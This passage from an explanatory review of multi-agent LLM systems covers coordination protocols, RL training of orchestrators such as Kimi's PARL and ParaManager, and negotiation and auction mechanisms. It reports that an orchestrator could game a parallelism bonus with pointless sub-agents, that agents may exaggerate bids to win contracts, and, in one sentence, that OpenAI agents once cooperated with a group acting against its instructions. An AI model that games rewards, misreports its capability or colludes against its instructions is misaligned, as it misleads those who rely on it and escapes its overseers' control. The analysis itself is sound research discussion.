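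The reported cost supports the same conclusion. If every agent reads the full output of all earlier ones, *N* agents read a total of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 outputs. That is 2,016 for 64 agents and 32,640 for 256, or about 16 times as many. Dochkina reports that the cost rose by a factor of 4.6, which is much less than Sequential would probably require. But the cost still rose slightly more than the number of agents, which quadrupled, and this is hard to reconcile with her description of the scaling as "sub-linear".

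So the best evidence for Sequential comes from groups of 8 and 16. She acknowledges that the waiting time could rule it out for very large groups and suggests running it in batches. With batches of 16, for example, 256 agents would need 16 steps, and each batch would read everything the previous batches had finished. But agents within a batch would choose their roles simultaneously, as they do under Shared, so they could duplicate each other's work. She leaves testing this variant to future work.

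### How far to trust the judge

All of Dochkina's quality scores come from LLM judges, GPT-4o in the earlier series and GPT-5.4 in the last. She used the same judge for every protocol within a series. She writes that the judge was always a different model from the agents, but she lists GPT-4o as both in the first series, though the agents in her comparison of protocols ran on other models. She warns that such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favour Sequential if each agent adds to a growing document. The tasks were synthetic, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

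The laptop study shows roughly how uncertain such grades are. Agachan and colleagues measured agreement among their five judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was between 0.22 and 0.30 for usefulness and lower for clarity. But the judges mostly agreed on which of two paired reports was more useful, which matters more for comparing protocols.

Two people then compared reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them. One preferred the team without a powerful manager in 14 of 20 cases, the other in 7 of 19. Dochkina's gaps are larger than the one in the laptop study, so human raters may well confirm them, but the disagreement between the laptop raters shows that she would need more than two people to check.

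### The evidence for central assignment

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that central control dominated in 2025, citing published case studies of systems deployed on one platform. Centrally controlled systems may be popular only because they are easier to build, but there is also experimental evidence in their favour.

The strongest evidence comes from work that a program can check. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming projects of 20 subtasks, each with its own tests. The researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand in one experiment and let the agents claim them while exchanging messages in the other. Both experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

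At the median, teams with assigned subtasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while self-organising teams worked 0.88 times as fast. The self-organising teams also failed a median of 19 tests during a run, against 4 for the assigned teams. Both differences held for each of the three models. The logs show that the self-organising teams did worse because agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed.

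Free choice had one advantage. When an agent was slow, others could take over subtasks it hadn't started, so teams lost less time waiting. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64 seconds in the assigned teams. The time saved was far too little to make up for the conflicts.

The experiment favours a plan made by people who already know the task. Mieczkowski and colleagues specified in advance which subtasks depended on which, so no agent had to work that out. An orchestrator facing an unfamiliar project might assign the subtasks badly. Version checks like MegaAgent's would also prevent some of the conflicts by stopping agents from silently overwriting files.

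These results conflict less with Dochkina's than they first appear to. The self-organising programmers made their choices simultaneously and sent messages about their plans, an arrangement similar to Broadcast, which also did worse than central assignment in Dochkina's pilot. Neither study supports letting agents divide up the work simultaneously, and Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't test agents that take turns.

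On other kinds of work, central control has no consistent advantage. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared several arrangements across nine models, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computation budget. One arrangement had an orchestrator, and another had agents discuss the problem as equals until they reached a consensus. The table gives the average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

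| Task | Orchestrator | Discussion among equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Repairing software | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The orchestrator performed best in finance, where one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings. The group of equals performed best on three of the other sets. The difference in software repair means little, because each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

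Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. The factor was 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 in discussions among equals and 17.2 when agents worked without communicating. They attribute the lowest figure to the orchestrator's ability to catch errors before they reach the final answer. But once they accounted for the other features of each system, this factor no longer predicted success. The groups also had at most four agents. The equals didn't choose separate roles, so the study is better evidence about central control than about free roles.

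Discussion among equals also works less well when some members know more than others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams scored up to 41.1% below their best member on machine-learning tasks, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to blend the expert's view with everyone else's, and did so more in larger teams. Dochkina's main comparison couldn't reveal this problem, because the agents in each group all ran on the same model. In a mixed group, the person who fixes the order would also have to decide where to put the strongest agent. The others can build on its work if it goes first, but they may also dilute it, whereas an expert that goes last can correct their mistakes only after they have divided up the task.

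## Training models to coordinate

MegaAgent's Boss and the agents in Dochkina's groups can make the same mistake in task after task because their weights never change. Other developers change their agents' weights through reinforcement learning (RL).

Reasoning is a precedent for training models to coordinate. Developers first got models to reason by asking for it in the prompt or by including worked examples. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The newsletter Understanding AI describes o1 as far more capable than earlier models. If a model can learn from results how to reason, it may also be able to learn how to work in a group. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, leaned toward this view in a June 2025 podcast interview. According to the newsletter, he thought that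 most work on groups of agents needed too much manual guidance and wouldn't scale naturally.

Groups are harder to train than a single model, though. One model writes a whole chain of reasoning, so a score for the answer is also a score for that model. When a hundred agents produce an answer together, the score doesn't show which of them were responsible for it.

### Why a group is hard to train

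Suppose the 12 agents checking the online shop receive a low score because one of them read the payment code carelessly and missed a serious flaw, while the other 11 did good work. If training gives all 12 the same low score, it discourages the good work along with the bad. Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose actions raised or lowered the score.

Many runs help identify a careless agent, because it will be present in more of the bad ones. But the number of runs needed grows with the size of the group. If each of *N* agents adds an independent amount to the score, and these amounts vary equally, one agent's work accounts for 1/*N* of the variance in the score. That is about 8% for 12 agents and 1% for 100.

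Developers could instead remove one agent, run the task again and see how far the score drops. This fails when two agents find the same flaw, since removing either changes nothing and neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids the problem by averaging what an agent adds to every group of the other agents. But 12 agents can form 4,096 groups and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰, so developers can only estimate it.

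Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works relevant to training models to coordinate. Twenty-three assign credit to individual agents, eight to the orchestrator and two to single messages. Only one of those two estimates how the result would have changed without the message. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a group to decide when to stop. He picked the works himself and warns that the counts don't measure the whole field.

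Training several agents at once creates a second difficulty. One agent may learn to skip the login code because its partner always reads it, while the partner is learning to leave it to others. Each has adapted to how the other used to behave, so no one reads the login code.

The third is a tendency towards working alone. A model that has never delegated will probably give vague instructions, so its first attempts at delegation may go badly. Training would then steer it away from delegating before it has practised enough to improve.

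Researchers faced the first two problems before large language models existed. In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained small neural networks to invent their own messages. In one puzzle, prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only by switching a light on or off, and one of them must announce when everyone has visited. One of their methods passed the receiver's error back through the message during training, and the sender used it directly to adjust the message. Language models can't easily use this method because they exchange words, which can't be changed by small amounts. Later methods estimated each agent's contribution to a shared score. COMA, which Zhang counts among the classical tools, compares an agent's action with the alternatives while holding its partners' actions fixed.

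### One learner, with partners that stay the same

The fullest public account of such training for a large commercial model is the technical report *Kimi K2.5*. The Kimi Team calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It avoids most of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. An attempt at a training task runs as follows:

1. The orchestrator receives the task and two special tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and instructions, and the other gives a sub-agent something to do.
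2. The orchestrator either does the next piece of work itself or starts a group of sub-agents, which run at the same time.
3. Each sub-agent keeps its own record of its work and sends back a single message when it has finished.
4. The orchestrator reads the messages and then starts another round or gives its answer.
5. The software scores the attempt and compares it with the average of several attempts at the same task. It then adjusts the orchestrator's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely.

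The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Early in training, the Kimi Team saved computation by using small models for them, and later switched to larger ones. Training treats the sub-agents' messages the same way as web pages that the orchestrator reads, and it does not correct a sub-agent that misreads a source.

The orchestrator is then the only agent that learns, and its sub-agents stay the same unless the Kimi Team replaces them. Some of the credit problem remains, because the orchestrator makes many decisions in one attempt and a single score covers them all. A good division of work can also score badly because a sub-agent made a mistake. *E³-Orch* (2026), which also trains only the orchestrator, addresses part of this by trying several alternative decisions from the same point in a task and comparing their outcomes.

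This choice also limits what the group can learn, because the sub-agents are not trained to write reports that suit an orchestrator and cannot warn one another.

### Bonuses that fade

The Kimi Team scores each attempt with a sum of three terms:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term measures whether the task succeeded and how good the result is. The parallel term is a bonus for starting sub-agents, and the finish term depends on the share of sub-agents that complete their part. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ that measures how well a task runs in parallel.)

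The parallel bonus counters the orchestrator's tendency to work alone, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that the orchestrator attempts a task eight times. It works alone four times and succeeds twice, and it delegates four times and succeeds once. With one point for success, the solo attempts average 0.5 and the delegated ones 0.25. Training therefore makes delegation rarer, and after enough rounds the orchestrator stops trying it. A bonus of 0.3 for starting sub-agents raises the delegated average to 0.55, which gives delegation a slight advantage, so the orchestrator gets practice at it.

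But an orchestrator could also collect this bonus by starting dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and added the finish term to prevent it. The term only partly helps, because a sub-agent given a trivial task, such as looking up today's date, will always finish it. The Kimi Team also lowers both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, which probably matters more, because by the end pointless sub-agents add nothing to the reward.

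The training tasks also encourage parallel work. The Kimi Team wrote tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, reading very long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but as training went on, both its accuracy and the average number of sub-agents running at once increased. Nobody specified how to divide the work, but people chose the rewards and selected tasks that are easier to finish when the work is divided.

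### Critical steps

The Kimi Team limits each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long a group takes when some of its work runs in parallel. An attempt consists of stages *t* = 1, 2, …, *T*. In each stage the orchestrator takes some steps (usually one), and any sub-agents it starts then run side by side. The stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ [ *S*(main, *t*) + maxᵢ *S*(sub *i*, *t*) ]

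Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The group does 63 steps of work, but the critical steps come to 1 + 40 = 41, because the first two sub-agents finish while the third is still working. If the orchestrator had divided the sub-agents' 62 steps evenly, each would have needed about 21, and the critical steps would have dropped to about 22. The group would have done the same 63 steps of work in about half the time.

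The 40-step part can be split evenly only if its pieces don't depend on each other. If it is a chain, like the hidden links in Mittal's test, the figure stays at 41 however many sub-agents the orchestrator starts. Under this limit, an orchestrator therefore gains by finding the longest part and breaking it up, not by adding sub-agents elsewhere.

However, it has little incentive to save money. If it started ten more sub-agents that also took 40 steps each, the total would rise from 63 to 463 steps, but the critical steps would remain at 41. A plan with fewer critical steps may also take more time, because downloading a large file and reading a short page each count as one step.

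### What the Kimi results support

The technical report compares the trained group with a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. One set, WideSearch, involves compiling large tables of facts from the web. Another is Moonshot AI's own and includes bulk downloads and texts of over 100,000 words.

| Tasks | Single agent | Single agent that clears its record when full | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
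|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot AI's own set | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The Kimi Team emphasises that using a group of agents raised the BrowseComp score by 17.8 points. A single agent gained 14.3 points when the software deleted its record each time the record grew too long and let the agent continue. The group therefore scored 3.5 points higher than this single agent, and it also needed far fewer critical steps.

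None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training, because the baseline is always an agent working alone. A fairer test would give the same sub-agents to a version of K2.5 that had not gone through PARL. Sub-agents can help without such training, as they did for one of the models Xia and colleagues tested on BrowseComp.

The report's longest worked example has the same weakness. A user asks for a web page about 24 hours of recorded video game play, and the orchestrator starts 32 sub-agents, one for each video file. It divides the work this way because of a rule that a person had written. In its reasoning, it cites an instruction file with the rule, which is to use parallel sub-agents for videos above a certain size.

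The Kimi Team reports that the group reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest savings at the highest target scores. The technical report describes this as execution time. The release page, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into up to 4.5 times less waiting. The page also claims an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the group five times as fast, more than the 4.5 times given as the maximum elsewhere on the page.

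The figures for the size of the group also come from the company:

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 27 January 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Sub-agents, at most | 100 | 300 |
| Steps, at most | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Claimed speed against one agent | Up to 4.5 times | About 4.5 times |

The limits for the newer model come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. The dates and the model's speed come from a help page, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, which gives "over 4,000 tool calls per task", while the release page lists 4,000 coordinated steps. Zhang treats the agent and step counts as limits the company reports, not as reproduced results.

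The limits on sub-agents and steps also imply short jobs. If 100 sub-agents share 1,500 steps, each takes 15 on average, and in K2.6 each takes about 13. A sub-agent in the BrowseComp tests could take up to 100 steps, but 15 sub-agents working that long would use up all 1,500. Moonshot AI claims the same speed for both models, although K2.6 can use three times as many sub-agents. Either the extra sub-agents don't shorten the work further or the company carried the old figure over.

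Outsiders can check the BrowseComp and WideSearch results, because both benchmarks are public and Moonshot AI has released the model's weights. They can't check the internal test of running time or the results on the company's own set of tasks in the same way.

### More agents at once, but not always less time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, including K2.5, on 400 problems of eight kinds. All ten used the same software and chose sub-agents from the same set of models. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and the software hid part of each problem from it, so it had to delegate.

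For each run, Gao and colleagues measured the average number of sub-agents working at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would have taken one piece after another divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speedup was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest speedup with a moderate number. The researchers conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of agents. An orchestrator loses the benefit of running more sub-agents if they wait for each other or repeat work.

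K2.5 also did poorly on accuracy. The table shows five of the ten orchestrators, with scores out of 100.

| Orchestrator | Average of the eight tasks | Searching the web for a table of facts | Downloading sets of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 38.7 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 31.7 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 40.4 | 30.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 29.6 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 12.1 | 36.5 |

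K2.5 came ninth of the ten on average. It came second to GPT-5.4 on two tasks that depend on giving sub-agents the right roles: finding the cause of a computer failure and exploring an unknown map for treasure. But the Kimi Team trained its orchestrator on wide searches and bulk downloads.

The most likely explanation is that some of what K2.5 learned applies only under its training conditions. In training, it could use tools itself, see the whole task and rely on sub-agents from its own model family. In SwarmBench, it had to choose among unfamiliar models and work from partial information. The result doesn't show that PARL made K2.5 worse, since Gao and colleagues had no version without PARL to compare it with. Nor does it compare trained orchestrators with untrained ones, because the developers of the leading models may have trained them to orchestrate too.

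Gao and colleagues also had language models grade each orchestrator on dividing the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. The orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining, and the weaker models did especially badly at it. PARL's two bonuses concern the earlier stages. Only its performance term depends on how well the orchestrator combines results, and that term also depends on everything else the system does.

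The researchers then improved several orchestrators without changing any weights. Their method, SwarmExp, draws lessons from earlier runs, including what each available model is good at, and adds them to the orchestrator's prompt. They report consistent gains on several tasks. SwarmExp addresses MegaAgent's inability to learn from its mistakes, and it takes less compute than RL. People can also read and correct the lessons.

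### A small model in charge of larger ones

The SwarmBench result raises the question of whether a trained orchestrator can work with agents it didn't train with. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its orchestrator, ParaManager, can. ParaManager has 4 billion parameters (weights) and directs sub-agents that have 20 to 30 billion. It calls sub-agents and ordinary tools in the same format. Each call returns a result with a status, such as a time-out or a format error, so ParaManager can try again in a different way.

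ParaManager was trained first by imitation and then by RL. In the first stage, it learned to imitate 4,470 records in which a larger model, acting as the orchestrator, had reached a correct answer. Where possible, the researchers chose records in which that model had recovered from a failed tool call. Imitation teaches the orchestrator to delegate with some competence before RL begins, so early failures are less likely to push it towards working alone. Kimi's parallel bonus is another way to address this problem.

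The second stage was RL on 3,742 mathematics problems. The researchers kept only problems that a larger model had solved in some of its eight attempts but not in all of them. This kind of training compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so a problem on which every attempt gets the same score has nothing to teach. As in PARL, only the orchestrator's own text counted in training. Each attempt earned up to one point for each of four things:

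- **Accuracy:** the final answer is correct.
- **Format:** the orchestrator's output follows the required template in every round.
- **Diversity:** half a point for making enough parallel calls per round on average, and half for using enough different tools.
- **Efficiency:** the text and the cost of the calls stay within a target. The points shrink beyond the target and reach zero at twice the target.

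The efficiency term in ParaManager's formula penalizes extra agents, which counting critical steps does not. But the formula adds its four terms together, so a correct, efficient and properly formatted attempt with too few calls to count as diverse earns three points, the same as an attempt that gets the answer wrong and does everything else perfectly. RL would favour the two equally. The Kimi Team avoids this by letting its bonuses fade, whereas ParaManager's diversity term has a fixed weight.

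Yuan and colleagues report that ParaManager nonetheless beat fixed workflows and other trained orchestrators in tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and that it kept working well with larger sub-agents not used in training. The tests were mostly short problems with a definite answer. In training, ParaManager could make at most four calls at once in each of 12 rounds, or 48 in all, so the results don't show whether the method works for hundreds of agents. A separate model with fixed weights also writes the final answer, so the training left out much of the skill that was weakest on SwarmBench.

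### What OpenAI has said about training peers

PARL and ParaManager train a manager, while OpenAI appears to train agents to work together as peers. According to Understanding AI, Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together.

Brown described this as "a very difficult thing to train" on a podcast by the technology news site The Information. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said this was because OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The models seemed to prefer working by themselves.

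This resembles the serial collapse that the Kimi Team describes, but the cause is different. According to the Kimi Team, an orchestrator can learn to work alone during the new training, in which feedback from the sub-agents is late, sparse and changeable. Brown's models had already learned the habit in earlier training. If he is right, training models to reason alone makes it harder to train them to work with others, and a developer might do better to introduce other agents earlier.

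When asked how OpenAI got past the difficulty, Brown mainly credited more general and more powerful models. According to the newsletter, something else probably changed too. In the newsletter's account, Brown doesn't say how OpenAI scores a group or divides the credit. He also doesn't say how many agents take part in training, whether they all learn at once, or how much better the resulting models work together than models without this training. OpenAI's runs with very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, don't settle these questions, because the agents also ran on a stronger model.

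Other companies have disclosed even less. Anthropic has described how 16 copies of Claude built a C compiler together, but Zhang found nothing in its public material up to May 2026 about whether the company had used RL to train them to coordinate. Good coordination in such a case could come from training, the prompt or the software around the agents.

### A trained manager or trained colleagues

The two kinds of training produce groups that work differently. Suppose a K2.5 orchestrator has one sub-agent reading the shop's login code and another reading the payment code. In its fifth step, the first finds that user sessions never expire. The second needs this information, but the first can't message it. The first reports to the orchestrator when it finishes, perhaps 35 steps later, and the orchestrator then has to start a new round to pass this on. If the agents were colleagues with a messaging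 tool, the first could tell the second at once. It could also interrupt the other ten with information they don't need, so colleagues have to learn when a message is worth sending and when to ignore one.

A trained manager is easier for a developer to build and examine. There is only one learner to score, and anyone who wants to know why the work went as it did can start with the manager's instructions. But every result has to pass through the manager, so with 300 sub-agents it must read and combine 300 reports. If it overlooks part of the task, the sub-agents cannot notice, because none of them sees the whole task.

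Agents trained to cooperate don't depend on one agent in this way, but each also tends to cooperate in whatever it does next. It may cooperate with an agent that serves somebody else, or with a group that has begun to act against its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

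## Fixing the rules of negotiation and leaving the content to the agents

A company can train its own agents to cooperate, but it can't train another company's agents, read their prompts or give them orders. When agents from different companies deal with each other, some researchers would drop the written procedure but keep a written protocol that fixes the types of message and specifies which ones commit the sender to something.

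One reason to fix the rules of negotiation is that software can then check messages in a fixed format before they reach anyone. If the online shop is for sale, for example, a program can reject an offer that arrives after the deadline without knowing whether the price is sensible. Another reason is that some rules make honesty the most profitable choice, which matters when agents could gain by misleading each other. Dochkina's Sequential and Broadcast protocols also fix who acts when, but they assume that the agents share a goal.

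### MCP and A2A

Agents built by different companies first need a common way to exchange messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes the two main standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets an agent find another agent, give it a task and negotiate with it. More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A.

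Suppose the shop's buyer wants a security firm to inspect the code. The buyer's agent reads the firm's Agent Card, a description of what the firm's agent can do, and sends that agent the task through A2A. The firm's agent then opens the files through MCP and updates the task's status from "working" to "completed".

Neither standard has rules about whether a deal is fair or a claim is true, so a message can be valid under A2A and still contain a lie.

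### Contract Net

The best-known protocol for dividing work by negotiation is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that had to share out tasks without a central controller. It has four steps:

1. **Announce.** An agent with a task to give away becomes its manager. It sends out a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder has to meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
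2. **Bid.** An idle agent that meets the conditions compares the announcements it has received and bids on one of them. The bid is binding.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the task to the best bidder. It can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
4. **Report.** The winner, now the contractor, does the work and sends back the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

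Both sides of the negotiation choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, sensors looked for the nearest manager, while managers wanted sensors spread across their area. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same steps for language-model agents, which state in their bids how long the work will take, what resources it needs and how confident they are.

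For example, suppose an agent wants someone to check the shop's payment code, and finding a serious flaw is worth $30 to it. Three agents bid, each asking for exactly what the work costs it:

| Bidder | Price | Stated chance of finding the flaw | Expected value | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 70% | $21 | $17 |
| B | $6 | 90% | $27 | $21 |
| C | $9 | 60% | $18 | $9 |

The manager picks B. But if A had claimed a 95% chance, its bid would have appeared to be worth $24.50 and it would have won. The manager would then have been $4 worse off on average than with B.

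Smith designed the protocol for cooperating computers, which had no reason to exaggerate in their bids. An agent whose owner earns money from every contract has an incentive to exaggerate, and it could also bid on everything and complete only the most profitable tasks. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension that addresses the second problem by making a contractor pay a penalty, agreed beforehand, if it backs out.

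### The number of messages with 500 agents

If one of 500 agents announces a task and all the others bid, the task takes 499 copies of the announcement, 499 bids, an award and a report, or 1,000 messages. With *N* agents, each task takes 2*N* messages. If every agent announces one task, the total is 2*N*², or 500,000 messages for 500 agents, and doubling the number of agents quadruples the total.

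Reading these messages also uses much of a language model's context window. If each bid is 100 tokens long, the manager reads about 50,000 tokens to assign a single task, which is a quarter of the context window in Anthropic's research system.

Smith included several ways to avoid this. Only idle agents bid. Losing bidders receive no reply, which saves 498 messages per task in this example. If the manager knows which 20 agents are suitable, it can send the announcement to them alone and needs only 42 messages. If it already knows the right agent, the two need to exchange only an award, an acceptance and a report. When most agents are busy, idle ones can advertise themselves so that managers don't have to keep announcing tasks.

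Even so, *COALESCE* (2025), which proposes a market for outsourcing tasks between agents, lists message overhead and congestion among Contract Net's weaknesses in large systems. Most of the savings depend on knowing in advance which agents suit a task, which is harder when the agents belong to strangers.

### LLM-X adds checks to the messages

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) adapts Contract Net to personal assistants that each represent one user. For example, to arrange a dinner, Alice's agent sends a call for proposals to her friends' agents, which reply with offers. Every message has a type, such as call, offer, acceptance or rejection, and a fixed set of fields that includes the sender, the recipients, the user's consent and an expiry time.

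A gateway checks the sender's identity, the format of the message and how often the sender writes. It then routes the message to one agent, a chosen group or everyone in the negotiation. One of three policies determines when Alice's agent may decide. Under High, the strictest, it has to wait for all the offers. The paper describes Low and Medium inconsistently. In one passage the agent accepts the first valid offer under Low, and in another it does so under Medium.

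Lorenzoni and colleagues ran the system with 5, 9 and 12 agents answering Alice's agent. In two-minute runs under the Low condition, the average delay was 1–3 milliseconds with five agents, 4–5 with nine and 5–7 with twelve. In a 12-hour run with twelve agents under the High condition, the delay averaged 6.18 milliseconds and didn't increase over time.

The agents in this test were Python scripts, not language models, although the paper calls it an evaluation of "LLM-based multi-agent negotiation at scale". A language model usually needs seconds to write an offer, so a few milliseconds of delay in the message system would hardly matter. Scripts also don't misread a call or send an offer in the wrong format, which are the errors the gateway is supposed to catch.

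The logs also give reason to doubt the negotiations. The two-minute runs under High recorded no acceptances. The 12-hour run had 1,612 calls and 9,672 offers, which is twelve offers for each of exactly half the calls. Either the other 806 calls got no answer or the software counted each call twice. In the two-hour runs, High was faster than Medium (6.0 milliseconds against 8.35), and Lorenzoni and colleagues report no measure of fairness, yet they conclude that stricter policies are slower and fairer.

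### Rules that make honesty pay

A gateway can check that a bid contains a number, but not that the bidder is being honest. Economists address this by designing rules under which bidders gain nothing by lying. In the standard example, the second-price auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an item is worth 90 to one agent, 65 to another and 40 to a third. If all three bid what the item is worth to them, the first wins, pays the second-highest bid of 65 and gains 25. It would pay the same price if it bid 100, and it would lose the item if it bid 60. The second agent could win by bidding 95, but it would then pay 90 for something worth 65 to it. An agent's bid determines only whether it wins, and the price depends on the other bids, so no agent can do better than bidding its true value. A mechanism with this property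 is called incentive-compatible.

The same idea works for tasks. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) has models compete for work by reporting a surplus, the value of their work to the buyer minus its cost. The winner's expected profit is its own true surplus minus the surplus the runner-up reported. In the payment-code example, B would expect to earn $21 − $17 = $4. If A won by exaggerating, it would expect to lose $4 ($17 − $21). A bears that loss only if its pay depends on the quality of its work, so the buyer needs a reliable way to grade it.

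A language model may not recognise when an honest bid is its best option. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions in which three agents had values between $0 and $49. They compared sealed bids with a format in which the price rises and each agent only chooses whether to stay or leave. Both formats have the same rule for who wins and what they pay. The table shows the average gap between bids and true values.

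| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid too little in sealed auctions, and bid closer to their true values when the price rose step by step. Explaining why honest bidding is safe also improved their choices, while telling them to think about their opponents' beliefs made them worse overall. The researchers deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to honestly, so the auction format probably matters less for current agents, at least in an auction this simple.

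### Which guarantees survive with language models

Albayaydh and Zhao tested bargaining as well as auctions. In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One gets 2 points for every unit of A and 1 for every unit of B, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400 points in total. If they split both goods evenly, they earn 300, or 75% of the maximum.

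Albayaydh and Zhao compared three conditions, in which agents negotiated in free conversation, with fixed message types, or with fixed message types and a program that checked each message. The program returned messages that broke a rule. It flagged an offer that was worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, but let it through. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two older Llama models from Meta.

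| Model | Condition | Ended in a deal | Average share of the maximum, when there was a deal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed types, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
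| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed types, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The gain in deals is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the three Llama 3.1 conversations scored as failures and found that two had ended in an agreement the software missed. Its true agreement rate in free conversation is therefore about 97%.

In free conversation, the agents did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that the models tend toward even splits because these sound fair, and that training may have made the models too agreeable, though the paper doesn't test this. Fixed message types helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but barely improved the other model's average. Checking for rule violations made results more consistent but didn't clearly improve them, probably because an even split breaks no rule.

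The auctions used the values 90, 65 and 40, with fixed types and checking throughout. The agent with the highest value won all 60 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90, while Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 in only one of 30 auctions. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that incentive compatibility doesn't automatically carry over to language models.

This conclusion is too strong if it means that the guarantee failed. Incentive compatibility means that no bid does better than the honest one, not that agents will find it. When the next-highest bid is 65, bids of 75, 90 and 100 all win at the same price, so bidding inexactly doesn't change the result. But if a rival bid its true value of 85, an agent that valued the item at 90 and bid 75 would lose it.

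In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs at low cost and without envy, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. They had to agree on an identical list within six rounds, and a programming error gave every condition the same instructions. The study therefore provides no evidence on fair division. It provides good evidence that fixed rules lead to a deal and that the auction picks the right winner, and some evidence that fixed rules help agents find better trades. The sample code passes messages directly between the models, so the tests may not have used A2A itself.

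### The Ripple Effect Protocol

An offer shows what an agent wants now, but not how it would react if conditions changed. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), agents send each offer with a sensitivity, which describes how they would react to such changes. For example, a shop in a supply chain might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier gained capacity.

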